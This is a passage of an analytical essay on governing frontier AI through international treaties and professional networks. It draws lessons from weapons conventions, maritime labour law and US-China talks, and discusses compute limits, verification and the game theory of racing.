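One study might measure child labour and another air pollution, so the team put the results on one scale by converting each into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). But a Z-statistic also rises with the amount of data, so a large one may reflect a small effect measured very precisely.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. They found no measurable benefit on average from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping or security. They also compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better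 results. If that holds for AI, a treaty that provided for inspectors but no penalties would probably fall short of its aims.

Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to work better, which favours talks between the United States and China over talks among 190 states. The effects were largest around the time of signing, much smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty took legal force. Poirier suggests that the negotiations themselves may produce much of the effect, because officials, campaigners and journalists are paying attention. Professional networks can take part in that stage without any legal powers.

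The review has limits. An average of zero can hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which *Lessons for COP30* credits with phasing out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The underlying studies also have trouble separating a treaty's effects from the character of the states that join it. Yonatan Lupu, a political scientist, has argued that this probably explains the finding that governments abuse human rights more after signing human rights treaties (Washington Monthly). Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, raise the opposite problem, that some apparent benefits may come from long-term improvements that would have happened anyway. Both arguments predate the review, but they apply to the kind of study it combined. The result on enforcement has the same weakness, because states may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

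Non-binding agreements between states may do no better. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code to discourage rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses that poorer countries needed. Researchers questioned experts and officials in four rich countries after 11 months and again after four years. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that most of those questioned knew of no significant change the code had caused.

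### Two weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union ratified the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against such weapons, discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors and for years found their explanation plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and found that the victims had lived or worked downwind of the plant.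 While the state controlled what the doctors could say, contact between scientists helped the false story survive.

Another professional, Vladimir Pasechnik, did expose the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. He had run a weapons institute in Leningrad. Governments later spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

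The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 member states. Members declare their weapons and relevant factories to an organisation in The Hague with several hundred staff. Its inspectors watched states destroy their stocks and still visit chemical plants. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles, which had totalled more than 72,000 tonnes.

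The inspectors have had less success with weapons that states hide. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up the weapons it declared, but went on using chemical weapons. The other members did not suspend its vote until 2021, and Russia used its veto to protect Syria at the Security Council. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) notes that no member has ever used this power.

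AI resembles both kinds of weapon in some ways. Training a leading model takes a large site full of chips, which inspectors can find and count much as they counted artillery shells. A finished model is about as hard to police as a freezer of bacteria, because it fits on a few disks and a laboratory can use it to design either a vaccine or a pathogen.

### What governments have agreed on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. China had not signed. Only the European Union had ratified the treaty, in May 2026, after its parliament consented by 455 votes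 to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The European Union is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

The convention would do little about the most capable models even if it were in force. It excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research on unreleased systems, including the internal models that METR and other evaluators worry about most. Each state can either apply the treaty's principles to private companies or address the risks from those companies through "other appropriate measures". Norway and the European Union chose the first option and Ukraine the second.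 The convention sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities and no penalty for a state that ignores it.

The UN has avoided binding rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI without telling governments what to do. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with civilian AI, and neither can carry out inspections. They may still give smaller countries independent advice that those countries could not afford to commission.

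The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had started, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

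Later that month, in Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. In the terms used for companies, the two states have adopted a norm in words. President Biden and Xi had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in 2024.

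### Proposals for a verified limit

Many people want much stronger measures. In September a bill in the US Congress proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and technology executives urged the UN to act, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. On 30 November OpenAI asked its rivals to agree on limits that would loosen as safeguards improved, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

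The most detailed proposals would limit the computing power a developer may use to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how such a limit could end, assuming that China and the members of NATO had signed. None of the earlier treaties Finke examined specifies the conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume.

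States would also want to be able to withdraw. Finke suggests four months' notice, because that is roughly how long the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken. If a country outside the treaty began building one, the members could leave in time to stay ahead. But a short notice period also helps a member that simply wants to escape its obligations, and four months is shorter than most of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

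*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models mathematically how long two countries could sustain a pause. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. It has less left to learn as it catches up, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret project costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the less time a country that cheats needs to reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other has to respond. In one numerical example, cooperation holds until month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the accumulation of chips is a good reason to restrict the growth of computing power as well as its use.

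Even a perfect count of chips would miss progress that comes from better algorithms. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models needed the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced chips to develop. No known method could find every computer of that size. Large experiments are easier to detect, and many ideas have to be tested in them before anyone knows whether they work on a big model.

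Scher therefore lists 28 ways to check whether a country was obeying limits on research, and many of them depend on the researchers themselves. Inspectors could interview researchers, work full-time inside laboratories, or regularly collect statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no forbidden research was under way. Whistleblowers could receive rewards and, if necessary, asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher thinks it is reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills, few enough for a well-connected profession to notice if a group of them disappeared into a secret project.

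This kind of checking will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a laboratory is doing. Scher adds that inspectors could monitor AI systems more intrusively than they could monitor people, with fewer legal and ethical objections. The number of possible offenders may also grow. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) warn that if dangerous abilities come to need less computing power, each method of enforcement will at some point stop working.

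### The two routes side by side

| | Professional networks | Treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first effect | About a year for trial registration (2004–05) | Four years from signature to legal force for the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993–97), after more than a decade of talks |
| Share of relevant developers reached | Twelve companies had frontier safety policies by the end of 2025, but none of the leading Chinese developers did | Potentially all of them, but the Council of Europe convention bound none by October 2026 |
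| Precision | High for seafarers' pay, low for most AI safety thresholds | High for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists substances by name, and low for the Council of Europe convention |
| Verification | By consent, as with METR at Anthropic in 2026, or by contract, as under the Accord in Bangladesh | By right for chemical weapons since 1997, and none for biological weapons |
| Cost of breach | $2.3 million for one clothing brand in 2018, but only criticism for Anthropic in February 2026 | Syria lost its vote in 2021, eight years after it joined |
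| Ease of exit | Immediate for a company's own policy, or at the end of a contract | Six months' notice when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 |

Networks are clearly faster than treaties, while treaties clearly reach further, though only after the right states ratify them. On the other four measures, cases of the same type differ from each other at least as much as the two types do. Private parties wrote the Accord, yet its verification was stricter than that of the Biological Weapons Convention, which states wrote. Registering a drug trial is also a small burden for a company compared with giving up a weapon or delaying a valuable model, so networks were faster partly because they asked for less.

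Exit clauses may weaken treaties less than they seem to. Governments can leave most arms control treaties within months, but they have to announce it, which warns everyone else. Anthropic also announced its retreat from its promise to pause, but a company with no published policy can change course without telling anyone.

### Whether networks and treaties compete

California and the European Union based their frontier safety rules on policies that companies had already written, which mostly counts against the worry that voluntary promises give governments an excuse not to legislate. Conflicts of interest are a better reason to keep the industry at a distance. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, adopted in 2003, requires governments to protect their health policies from the interests of tobacco companies. Many AI engineers own shares in their employers, so if they help draft a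 treaty, governments should also hear from experts with no stake in the result.

Shipping offers the best evidence that the two routes can support each other. In 2001 shipowners' and seafarers' organisations jointly asked the ILO to merge dozens of older maritime standards into one treaty, and both took part in the negotiations. The ILO's members adopted the Maritime Labour Convention in February 2006 by 314 votes to none. It could take effect only after at least 30 states, together holding a third of the world's shipping tonnage, had ratified it. Ratifications reached that threshold in August 2012, and the convention took effect a year later.

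Larger ships on international voyages now have to carry a certificate of their working conditions, and port officials can detain a ship for serious breaches. Ships from countries outside the convention get no better treatment, so an owner gains little by registering a ship in one of those countries. Unions can complain to port officials on a crew's behalf, so even in a country that bans sympathy strikes, a union inspector can get a ship held in port if officials accept the complaint.

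Alongside the convention, the unions' own campaign still wins wages above the legal minimum. Unions and owners also helped write amendments to the convention, in force since 2017, that require owners to insure against abandoning their crews. Some owners and flag states still ignore the rules, and abandonments reached a record high in 2025.

An AI treaty could copy two of these features. It could take effect once it covered a set share of the world's AI computing power, regardless of how many states had joined. Members could also bar companies from selling models that had not passed the required tests, wherever the developer was based. But the first feature would give the United States, and perhaps China, an effective veto, because so much of the computing power is in those two countries. The second would be hard to enforce against models that anyone can download.

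The ILO's newest convention directly covers part of the AI workforce. Governments, employers and workers' representatives adopted Convention 193, on work through digital platforms, on 12 June 2026. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs the convention covers, alongside delivery and ride-hailing. *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* (Dragstra, 2026) cites a World Bank estimate of 154 to 435 million platform workers in 2023, though only some of them work on AI.

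The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) would require countries to promote platform workers' right to organise and bargain, whether or not they count as employees. This would help self-employed data workers, who might otherwise risk breaking antitrust law by acting together. Platforms would have to tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, explain harmful decisions on request, and review decisions to suspend an account. Workers could leave a situation that put their own life or health in imminent danger, but they would gain no specific right to refuse a task on the grounds that the resulting model might endanger others.

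Convention 193 takes effect 12 months after two countries ratify it, which means June 2027 at the earliest. States may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers, but they must consult employers and workers first and explain their reasons to the ILO. A state that ratifies must consult both groups again when it puts the convention into practice, and it cannot withdraw until ten years after the convention first takes effect. Even if no frontier developer's home country joined, ratification by Kenya or the Philippines would protect data workers there. But a platform could move the work elsewhere, as Meta did with content moderation.

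Experts are already preparing texts for a broader AI treaty. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the UN. Its contributors came from companies such as Tencent and MiniMax and from universities in Britain, Germany and Brazil. Lawyers are doing similar work. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states could limit frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can audit. Such drafts can save governments time if they decide to negotiate, but cannot make governments willing to do so.

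### Whether states can stop a race they are in

A government can require every company in its country to slow down together, so that none falls behind the others, and can enforce this by controlling chips and electricity. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* evidently accepted this argument, since they addressed their request to the American government. Voters may support such a requirement too. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

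Governments are racing too. The US government restricts the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and it punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on military use. If it held American companies back, it would worry about falling behind China, much as OpenAI worries about falling behind Google.

Whether a treaty could end such a race depends on what each country would gain by breaking it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to winning but fears that the other will not hold back. Winning could provoke a war or produce a system that nobody controls. The more familiar prisoner's dilemma differs in that each side does best by racing while the other holds back. Some invented scores for one country show why this matters:

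| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 1 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back scores 4*p* on average. In the trust dilemma, racing scores 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. Inspections that convinced each side that the other was complying would be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores 1 + 4*p*, which is always one point better than holding back. Verification alone cannot help there, so the treaty needs a penalty worth more than one point, or more than two if cheats escape it half the time.

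*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that if leaders understood the danger, a treaty would probably need little enforcement. That is possible, but the argument holds only if both governments believe that victory would be worse than restraint, and neither has acted as if it does. A president who thinks superintelligence would be controllable and decisive in war sees a prisoner's dilemma. Scientists could change how leaders judge the value of winning by providing evidence that developers cannot reliably control their systems. American physicists had a similar influence on Soviet thinking about missile defences.

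Governments have sometimes made agreements while racing each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 while both were building more nuclear warheads. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control in AI, partly because companies rather than governments lead the technology and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. In the meantime, they favour confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information without accepting limits. The new channel for AI incidents could become such a measure if engineers on both sides were allowed to use it. But governments can also let limits lapse, as they did in February 2026 when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired.
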